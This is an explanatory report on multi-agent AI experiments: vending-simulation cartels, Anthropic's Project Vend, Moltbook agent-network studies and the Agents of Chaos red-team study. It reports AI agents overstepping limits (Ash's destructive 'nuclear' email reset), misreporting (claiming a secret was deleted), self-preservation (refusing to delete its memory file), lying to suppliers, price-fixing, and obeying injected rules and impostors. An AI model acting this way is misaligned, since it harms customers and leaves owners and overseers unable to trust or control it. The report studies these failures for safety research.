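### Price agreements from February to September 2026

In the February round, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a cartel on its own initiative. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself: "My pricing coordination worked!" It also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the newer model.

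Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them was about coordination.

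At one point in a game, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same game, it considered offering a price agreement to a rival called Owen, because both were losing money by undercutting each other a penny at a time. It noted that the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

In July, Claude Opus 5 faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. Much like seller A in the water example, Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic. Opus 5 also tried to become its rivals' wholesaler, which would have let it profit from their sales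 as well as its own.

The agents in the September round did not collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts about thirty times that Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it.

| Round | Games | Price agreements | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | Fable 5 proposed, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused | Fable 5 finished last |
| July | 6 | Opus 5 took part in every game | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
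| September | 4 | none | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

The July balances come from TechFeed. TechRepublic and Vending Times credit Opus 5 with $11,182 in the competition, but Andon Labs lists that figure as the model's average when it ran a machine alone.

There is little evidence that the agents profited from the cartels. Fable 5 started every cartel in its round and finished last, and Opus 5 finished second. Balances were higher in September, when there were no cartels, than in July, but the September models were different and probably better at the job. Competition cost the agents money. When each ran alone, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, roughly a third more than each made in the Arena.

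### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but kept lying to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's rates.

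Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match $2.45, then told another supplier that the first one's price was $2.45. It also wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. This is potentially worse than a single lie, because the agent will find the policy whenever it rereads them. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four September games, was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

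Some agents treated customers badly. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games in July, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring refund requests saved money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 over the same six games and still won the round. That was about $109 a game, or only 1.5% of its average final balance.

### Whether "collusion" is the right word

The Arena's cartels were consistent with the goal of the agents' employer, a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff, which had asked for as much profit as possible. A cartel can deliver that if its members keep to the agreement. But the agents were acting against their customers and the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to fix prices, and an employer's instruction to maximise profit is no defence. "Collusion" is therefore accurate in its ordinary legal sense, even though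 the agents were loyal to their employer. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that the Act might apply and later proposed price floors anyway, along with a plan to divide up the products.

The set-up encouraged collusion. The prompt made the bank balance the only criterion, the rules allowed agents to collaborate, and the management ignored every complaint. But under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel, and Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it. The instruction to maximise profit therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Controlled studies of pricing by language models can better measure the effect of this instruction, because they can change the wording while keeping the model the same.

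Some agents thought they were in a simulation, at least some of the time. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Vending Times reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, considers it unclear whether models recognise the experiment for what it is. An agent that cheats imaginary customers might treat real ones properly, so the Arena is a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would fix prices. It would still be unwise to rely on agents treating real customers better, because agents in the AI Village have also written that they were in a simulation, although their emails went to real people.

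Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation even when Andon Labs tried to make it, so it did not act as if anything was allowed there. The company speculates that the model avoids the offences that are easiest to detect. One refusal is weak evidence for this, and the model's training may instead have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

The agent's beliefs make no difference to a customer who pays $3 for water that would otherwise cost $2, but they matter to the developer, who has to decide whether to change the prompt, retrain the model or stop competing agents from emailing each other.

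### Claudius gets a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop with real customers. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom under the name Claudius. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it better tools, and appointed another agent running on the same model, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel the two agents shared.

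In one memo, Seymour congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, announced a quarterly target of $15,000, banned profit margins under 50% and ended with an order to "Build the empire". The memo listed revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the amount still needed as $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Anthropic had wanted to stop both habits. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. Claudius regularly asked Seymour for permission to treat a customer leniently. Seymour refused more than a hundred of these requests and approved about eight times as many.

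The shop did start to make money, and by the later months few of its weeks were loss-making. Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the manager, Seymour, but the company kept changing the set-up throughout the second phase, so no one can separate Seymour's effect from everything else. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its prompt required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers that requirement one of the most useful changes. The staff had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

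Another new agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other merchandise, much of it at a decent profit. Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to a clear division of work, in which Clothius handled merchandise while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Seymour's job, by contrast, was to review decisions Claudius had already made.

### Eternal transcendence

The two agents could write to each other at any hour, and Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night. In the exchange Anthropic published, Seymour announces "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrates going from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius calls this the pinnacle of achievement, repeats Seymour's phrase, and adds an "ultimate final" confirmation. Claudius's summary of the night's work includes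 27 notes about the journey.

The exchange is a loop, although the wording changes with each message. Each agent treats the other's message as something to answer, and the easiest answer to praise is more praise. Declaring the conversation finished doesn't end it, because the other agent replies to confirm. A customer's question would normally bring the agents back to business, but there were no customers at night. Anthropic compares the exchange to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", its name for the drift towards gratitude and spiritual talk that it had already seen in conversations between copies of Claude.

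A single agent can also get lost in this way. In *Vending-Bench*, the original single-agent test, Petersson (2025) found that every model had some runs that went off course. In some, the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and in others it fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the point when the context window filled, so Petersson doubts that limited memory caused them. Seymour, a second agent, kept such a loop going instead of interrupting it, and the all-night conversations stopped only after more forceful prompting from Anthropic.

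### Why Seymour was a weak check on Claudius

A second reviewer is useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose Claudius approves 20 of every 100 bad requests. If Seymour reviews those 20 and independently misses a fifth of them, only four get past both agents. But if the arguments that persuade Claudius usually persuade Seymour too, and Seymour misses nine-tenths of the 20, then 18 get through and the second review prevents only two mistakes.

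Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect since both ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour's instructions gave it a sterner manner but did not remove that tendency. Perhaps it could refuse discounts and still approve refunds because its targets were about sales and margins, while a customer asking for a refund was asking for help.

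The onion contract is an example of a shared blind spot. An Anthropic engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Neither agent had considered the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958 that bans this kind of contract. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told them about the law.

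Seymour also depended on Claudius for some of its information. Anthropic lent the shop to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters set out to exploit it. According to the reporter's account in To Vima, within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The reporters then forged a document in which the company's board took away Seymour's powers. According to a passage from the article quoted on Hacker News, Seymour discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it. Claudius had no independent knowledge of the board either, so it could not help Seymour verify the document. With a list of the real directors, or a rule that only Anthropic could change the management, Seymour could have rejected it.

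Using a different model as the manager might help. The Arena offers some indirect evidence for this, since GPT-5.5 refused price agreements that Opus 4.8 accepted. But refusing to join a scheme is easier than noticing one in another agent's reports, and no one ran Project Vend with another company's model as the manager.

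## Moltbook: a social network of tens of thousands of agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents belong to thousands of separate owners, unlike those in the AI Village and the shops, where one organisation chose the agents, set their goals and kept the transcripts. People can read the forum, but in principle only agents post, comment and vote. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built the site with his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the site had a claimed 1.5 million agents five days after he began.

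The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes how they work. An owner defines the agent's personality in one file, and Moltbook supplies a second file with instructions for using the site and suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". A timer starts the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent reads its feed, decides whether to post or comment, and stops until the timer goes off again. Posts go into topic communities called submolts, and upvotes add to the author's "karma". Away from the site, the agents work as personal assistants and coding agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

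An agent's post on Moltbook may respond to other agents, follow its owner's file, take up a topic the site suggested, or repeat what its model learned in training. Its owner may also have just told it what to write. Outside researchers have only the public posts, comments and votes, so they have to infer which of these led to a post.

### From the launch to October 2026

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By the autumn, the site was gaining roughly 10,000 posts a day but only a few tens of new agents.

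The headline figure of 1.5 million agents counted accounts, not active participants. About 185,000 accounts posted or commented in those eight months. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone, traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Spam also distorts the other totals. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with comments. These made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the comments collected.

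Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the site is still running. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

### A lobster religion and few replies

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook's first nine days, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched this text for keywords in ten social categories and counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of economic matters. They concluded that the agents had developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god called Lorb, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

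Like Altera's count of Pastafarians in Project Sid, these figures measure only which words the agents used. A post that proposes a constitution counts as governance even if no agent votes on it or obeys it. Nearly half of the submolts (47.3%) went inactive within an hour of their creation. Zhang and colleagues describe the society as maturing because agents talked mostly about identity in the first two days and mostly about governance and trade later. But newcomers tend to introduce themselves, and at first nearly everyone was a newcomer, so the share of introductions would have fallen anyway as newcomers became a smaller part of the site.

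The same study found little sign of relationships between agents. If A comments on B's post, that link is reciprocal when B also comments on one of A's. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.1% of links were reciprocal. Ning Li, who covered the first fourteen days, found 1.09% and compares this with 20–30% in human social networks.

The low rate of reciprocal links may have causes other than indifference. In Ning Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts came from new posts in the feed, so an agent may rarely have met the same agent twice. Spam accounts that comment on tens of thousands of posts also create links that few authors will return. Missing data lowers the measured rate further, because counting a reciprocal link requires comments in both directions. A collection that randomly misses half of all links will make half of the returned links it captures look unreturned. Ning Li had 447,043 of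 the 3.86 million comments from his period. The true rate may be several times the one he measured, though probably still well below the human rate.

Conversations were also shallow. In the first nine days, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and no thread went more than four levels deep. Some later threads went deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that the deepest chain of replies was typically three levels and rarely more than seven. As a discussion grew, it gained more direct replies but hardly any depth.

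Zhang and colleagues found that average sentiment on the site fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 on the scale they used within 48 hours, as the site went viral on 30 January and many new agents joined. They compare this to early internet forums, where a rush of newcomers overwhelmed the existing norms. If the comparison is right, the average could have fallen without any agent changing its tone. Finding out whether the newcomers made the early members more negative would require tracking those members separately.

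### Whether votes and conversations change an agent

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks the central question about Moltbook, whether posting there is social or "an as-if performance". Two large studies looked for evidence that the society changes its members and reached opposite conclusions.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February. For each agent with upvotes, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most popular one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with less. They concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

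This measure has no control group, and chance alone produces some of the pattern. Suppose an agent writes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular. On average (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, which is a share of

(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 38% for one with four, and it approaches 50% as the number of posts grows. So 35% is roughly what would be expected by chance for an agent that posts three or four times. The 60% is higher than expected by chance, but it could arise if upvotes were easiest to get in the crowded first days, since an agent's best post would then tend to come early.

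Feng and colleagues also checked whether agents stuck to the persona in their public description. They measured how similar each agent's posts were to its description by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. After their most popular post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their persona, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity also fell over an agent's first week, whether or not a popular post came in between. Few posts resembled the persona to begin with. Only 5.83% passed a threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and descriptions would pass.

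The other study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), was led from the University of Maryland. It defines socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents. The definition excludes drift the agent would show anyway and the effect of outside events.

The researchers first tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into blocks (of ten, for example) and compared the top 30% of each block by score with the bottom 30%. If agents do learn this way, their next block should move towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones. They then shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost completely.

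In their second test, Li and colleagues checked whether an agent's posts became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it. They compared around twenty of the agent's posts from before the comment with twenty from after. The later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Agents did not move towards the site's average either, and the most active agents changed least. Li and colleagues attribute what agents write to the underlying model or the initial prompt.

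The shuffled scores make this the better-controlled study, because any change that comes with time appears in both sets of results. It could still have missed an effect, because the vote test needs about twenty posts from an agent and the average agent in *MoltNet* wrote seven. Agents may also have had little feedback to learn from. An analysis by Wang and others, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that a tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, so for most agents the best and worst posts in a block probably differed by very few votes.

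The two studies' measures can also give different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent that describes itself as a gardening assistant gets its most upvotes for a post about compost, and the next day its owner sets it to promoting a cryptocurrency. Its posts become less like its description, so the *MoltNet* measure shows drift after a reward. The Maryland measure shows no adaptation, because the posts do not become more like the compost post. Both results are correct, even though the upvotes did not influence what the agent posted.

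Influence is easier to find within a single thread. Feng and colleagues used a model judge to label hostile messages and found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared to 3.6% elsewhere. Some topics may provoke hostility on their own, but an agent also has the hostile post in its prompt when it replies. The post's influence ends with the session unless the agent writes something to its memory and acts on it later. The public data do not include the memory files. A cleaner experiment would run two copies of an agent with the same model and files, and let only one use the site.

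On current evidence, an agent's prompt and model explain what it writes about better than the society does. The Maryland tests measured only content, so it is still unknown whether upvotes make agents post more often.

### Templates, complaints and warnings

The evidence for shared norms has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts in 189 submolts and used a model to judge whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 submolts, at least one group did. However, 30.4% of posts across the whole dataset had a title that appeared three times or more.

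In *MoltNet*, 57.2% of posts belonged to one token scheme, mbc-20, in which an agent claims tokens by posting a fixed line of code. They made up 96% of posts on 9 February. These posts look alike because the scheme requires the format, and an agent can produce them without learning anything from its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues found that one operation had posted the same text for another token 2,411 times under 136 names. If agents were adopting one another's habits, their posts should have grown more alike over time. Li and colleagues found that posts clustered more closely for about three days and then stopped growing closer.

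Agents objected to the spam. In submolts about other subjects, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token scheme, 305 of them complaints such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from submolts that had received no spam. These complaints are the best evidence of norm enforcement on the site, although they do not show that any spammer stopped.

Some agents also warned each other about danger. Feng and colleagues report Manik and Wang's finding that posts with instructions an agent could carry out were more likely to draw replies cautioning against unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that 7.5% of responses to manipulative posts were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the post, and 17.0% discussed it as philosophy.

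Developers already train models to caution people about risky commands, so an agent could give these warnings on its first visit. The warnings therefore may not reflect a social norm among the agents. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if agents warned more often after seeing others do so.

A later study, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026), shows how a few accounts can look like a community. It covers 15 days from 19 April, when 3,479 authors wrote 202,213 posts. Cha and Kim used a model to identify claims about AI agents as a group in 1,706 posts, such as what agents have in common and what others owe them. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal and regulatory news and 3.0% of posts that weren't about news.

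Only 26 of the 227 authors in the analysis made any such claim, and one author wrote 46% of those about legal news, so the pattern may not reflect how the population as a whole reacts to threats to its standing. When Cha and Kim adjusted for differences between authors and posts, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second model, used as a check, confirmed only 38% of the claims the first had identified. Cha and Kim acknowledge that a few busy accounts whose prompts or training inclined them towards the subject would produce the same data.

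### How much people wrote or steered

In its first days, Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and its open database let people post under any agent's name. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively.

Ning Li tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook was driven by people, using the timing of posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals unless a person steps in with instructions, which can come at any time. He used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18. Three gaps of half an hour and one of 14.5 hours have the same average but give 1.5. He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts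 above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

These labels can be wrong. The timer only gives an agent the chance to post. If the agent posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts a quarter of the time has a coefficient of 0.87 with no human involved. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. The site also went offline at the start of February, for 44 hours according to Ning Li. Adding one 44-hour gap to twenty regular four-hour gaps raises the coefficient from 0 to 1.4, which is in the human range, unless the calculation leaves out the outage. Conversely, a spam script that a person sets to run every hour would count as autonomous.

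The outage is also his main check on the method, because owners had to log their agents in again. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared to 36.9% overall. That makes sense if attentive owners brought their agents back first. Yet he also writes that timer-driven agents resumed before their owners returned. The start and end times he gives for the outage are also 68 hours apart.

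He traced six themes that had made headlines, including machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. But he could classify only four of them by timing, and 84.7% of all classified accounts were also not autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would give the same result about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

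Some cases have more direct evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage, is in the instructions that Moltbook gives every agent. Posts that followed the site's suggested topics received 4.9 times as many upvotes as other posts.

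Human steering most weakens the claims about spontaneous religion and government, because a person could have started either with one instruction. It also weakens the Maryland result. An agent whose owner chooses its topics cannot adapt them to upvotes, so the lack of adaptation may partly reflect the owners' choices. Repeating the vote test on accounts with regular timing would help, though the timing labels are rough. Researchers have more control in a laboratory, where they know who is giving the instructions. *Agents of Chaos*, for example, ran six OpenClaw agents with email and shell access for two weeks.

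### The popularity of manipulative posts

Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks had an average score of 309.3, compared to 51.3 for other posts. The four highest-scoring posts on the site all used what the researchers call social engineering. For example, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" encouraged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. The researchers suggest that training models to be thoughtful makes them treat such posts as interesting ideas.

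The scores are poor evidence for this. EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, who wrote three of the four posts, are among four accounts that Ning Li identified as a bot farm. Those four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in his initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Another post had described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once.

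Those four posts have a combined score of about 2.77 million. The detector flagged 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. Even if each attack were a separate post, the four would account for 56% of the total score, and the rest would average about 136. If many of the attacks were in comments, that average would be lower, and the remaining attack posts might not outscore ordinary ones.

Attack posts also drew more comments, 8.0 on average compared to 3.8. The four top posts account for little of that gap, so agents may have been more inclined to reply to attack posts, unless spam accounts favoured them too.

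## Agents of Chaos: six agents with email and shell access for two weeks

In February 2026, David Bau's research group at Northeastern University gave six agents their own email accounts and computers, and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them however they liked. The group had planned a fun weekend experiment, according to Northeastern's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe sixteen cases and link to the logs, the kind of record that Moltbook's researchers lacked.

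### The agents, their owners and their visitors

All six agents ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold behind Moltbook. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any shell command on its own virtual machine, which stayed on day and night. The agents and researchers talked by email and in channels on the chat service Discord. Every agent had an owner, who set it up and had the final say over it, and everyone else was a visitor. Chris Wendler owned Ash and Flux, and a colleague, Andy, owned Doug and Mira.

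OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term memory in text files that the agent can edit. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits to such files by the agents Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days. Ash also wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, and Doug designed a protocol for communication between bots, though no researcher had asked for either. Agents in the AI Village also tended to produce documents.

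Apart from writing, the agents rarely started anything on their own. A timer prompted them every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, and they could schedule their own jobs, but most of their actions followed a message from a person. They tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently.

### What a search for failures can establish

The group encouraged visitors to try to "break" the agents, much as a company might hire someone to break into its own network. Like the AI Village's episodes, the resulting cases show that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often each one does. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and visitors could change their approach after a refusal.

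If an agent has a 2% chance of giving in on each attempt, the chance that it gives in at least once in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The resulting case report could look the same as one about an agent that gives in every time.

The study does not allow a comparison of the two models either. The Kimi and Claude agents were on different servers with different owners, and visitors did not test them equally. The project's website, also called *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), lists Ash in eight of the sixteen cases. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice that an agent should not take messages from several users, least of all untrusted ones. The results therefore apply best to owners who ignore that advice, for example by adding their agent to a group chat.

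Most of the failures happened only when a visitor was trying to cause one. A few came from ordinary requests, and these are a better guide to what an agent might do when nobody is provoking it.

### A conversation that lasted an hour, or nine days

At the start of the experiment with loops, a user kept two agents talking by stepping in every few messages. The agents seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. The user's role was discovered only afterward.

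The researchers then tried to create a real loop. A visitor told Ash and Flux that whenever one posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Each reply was reasonable, but it also contained a question, so the exchange had no natural end. The agents began with a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

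In the revised version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), this exchange lasts about an hour on 8 February and ends when the agents shut down their own relay jobs. The first version, dated 23 February, gave a duration of at least nine days and a total of about 60,000 tokens. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeats both figures, but the revision gives no token count. The hour is more credible because the group has since checked the paper against its logs. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* suggestions page collects the proposed corrections. The researchers may have assumed that the agents were still talking when the test period ended, nine days after 8 February.

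Token use was small in either case, since 60,000 tokens would fill only 6% of Claude Fable 5's context window. But if the agents used them all in one hour, that is 1,000 tokens a minute, or 1.4 million a day if nobody stopped them. Ash and Flux did stop, unlike the two shop agents that congratulated each other all night, so an agent told to keep replying will not necessarily do so indefinitely.

Background programs were a more lasting problem. When a visitor asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash checked for about three minutes and finished. The visitor then asked it to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor that same file. Ash wrote two scripts that would run forever, one to update the file and one to watch it, then announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on. Asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that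 would be hard to stop. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

Handing a repetitive check to a script is sensible, and a human programmer would probably do the same. But a script can't notice, as an agent can, that a conversation has become pointless. Although the visitor designed this request to cause a loop, Ash came up with the permanent processes itself.

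An ordinary instruction also caused a loop involving only one agent. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering emails it had already answered. The instruction didn't specify when an email was dealt with. The researchers took several days to fix the problem. They first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, then limited it to unread messages.

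While Ash and Flux were comparing notes on their projects in a shared channel, Flux saw its own earlier messages, labelled with its user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second Flux. It began posting its source code so that the two Fluxes could compare. Ash correctly explained what was happening but did nothing to stop it, and Flux took about six minutes to realize its mistake.

### The email that Ash did not delete

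Natalie Shapira, the study's lead author, asked Ash by email to keep a secret, a made-up password. Ash agreed, then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for another way and suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash reset the account and reported that the secret was gone.

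Wendler then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Ash had only wiped its local email software, which Wendler had to reinstall. It was reasonable for Ash to look for an alternative to the missing tool and to ask for confirmation, but it asked the visitor instead of Wendler, who owned the set-up it was about to destroy. The reset also cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, so it could not check there whether the deletion had worked.

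The next day, Wendler asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day's events. Ash's post on Moltbook included the claim "Nuclear options work". A day later, people outside the lab told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting Natalie's password without authorisation. Natalie had given Ash the password herself, and the email still existed. No visitor had planned this small false-belief cascade, in which the other agent presumably had no source except Ash's post.

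Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent's false report does more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, because people and other agents may base later decisions on the report. For example, a colleague who read that Ash had deleted the password would have no reason to change it.

### Rules that one agent passed to another

Agents can teach each other useful skills. Doug had learned with some human help to download research papers, and a researcher prompted it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because the website blocked Mira's machine. Mira investigated and described the problem, and Doug suggested a different address, which worked.

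A visitor persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for running the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the visitor could still edit the text. When he added harmful instructions to it, Ash refused about half the time at first but eventually followed all of them. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed several people from the server, including Shapira. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules without being told to.

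Any agent that relied on the link would be taking its rules from a stranger who could rewrite them, even though it is sensible to agree on rules for a shared server and tell newcomers about them. This appears not to have happened, since Shapira and colleagues describe Ash sharing the document but no other agent obeying it. Mira did adopt what Doug taught, but that was harmless. The study therefore recorded one agent spreading unsafe rules and, in a separate case, one agent learning from another. The two could plausibly combine, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract's phrase "cross-agent propagation of unsafe practices" suggests.

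Ash also spread a false alarm. On 19 February, after the two-week test, Shapira posed as Ash's owner and told it about an emergency she had invented, which included a serious accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the warning to all its contacts. Within minutes, several people in the study wrote to ask her about it. The study has no comparable record of how agents that received the warning responded.

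### Whose instructions count

The agents did most of what visitors asked if it looked harmless, even when it didn't benefit their owners. Ash gave one visitor a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Shapira and colleagues treat this compliance as a failure to distinguish owners from everyone else. But Shapira also says the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked. Running a harmless command for a visitor was therefore arguably part of the job, though handing over other people's emails is harder to justify.

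In one conversation, Ash recognised that someone claiming to be Wendler was an impostor and refused to cooperate. Its suspicion did not carry over to a separate conversation, where it accepted the same person as its owner and let him erase its memory files and change its name.

The clearest example of confused authority began with a real mistake by Ash, which published an account of its first week of emailing that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, which would have been a proportionate remedy, but Alex rejected this and kept asking for more. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server. It would not show him its full memory file, only the changes it had made. It first offered to delete the file but then refused, saying that this would end its existence "as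 a coherent agent".

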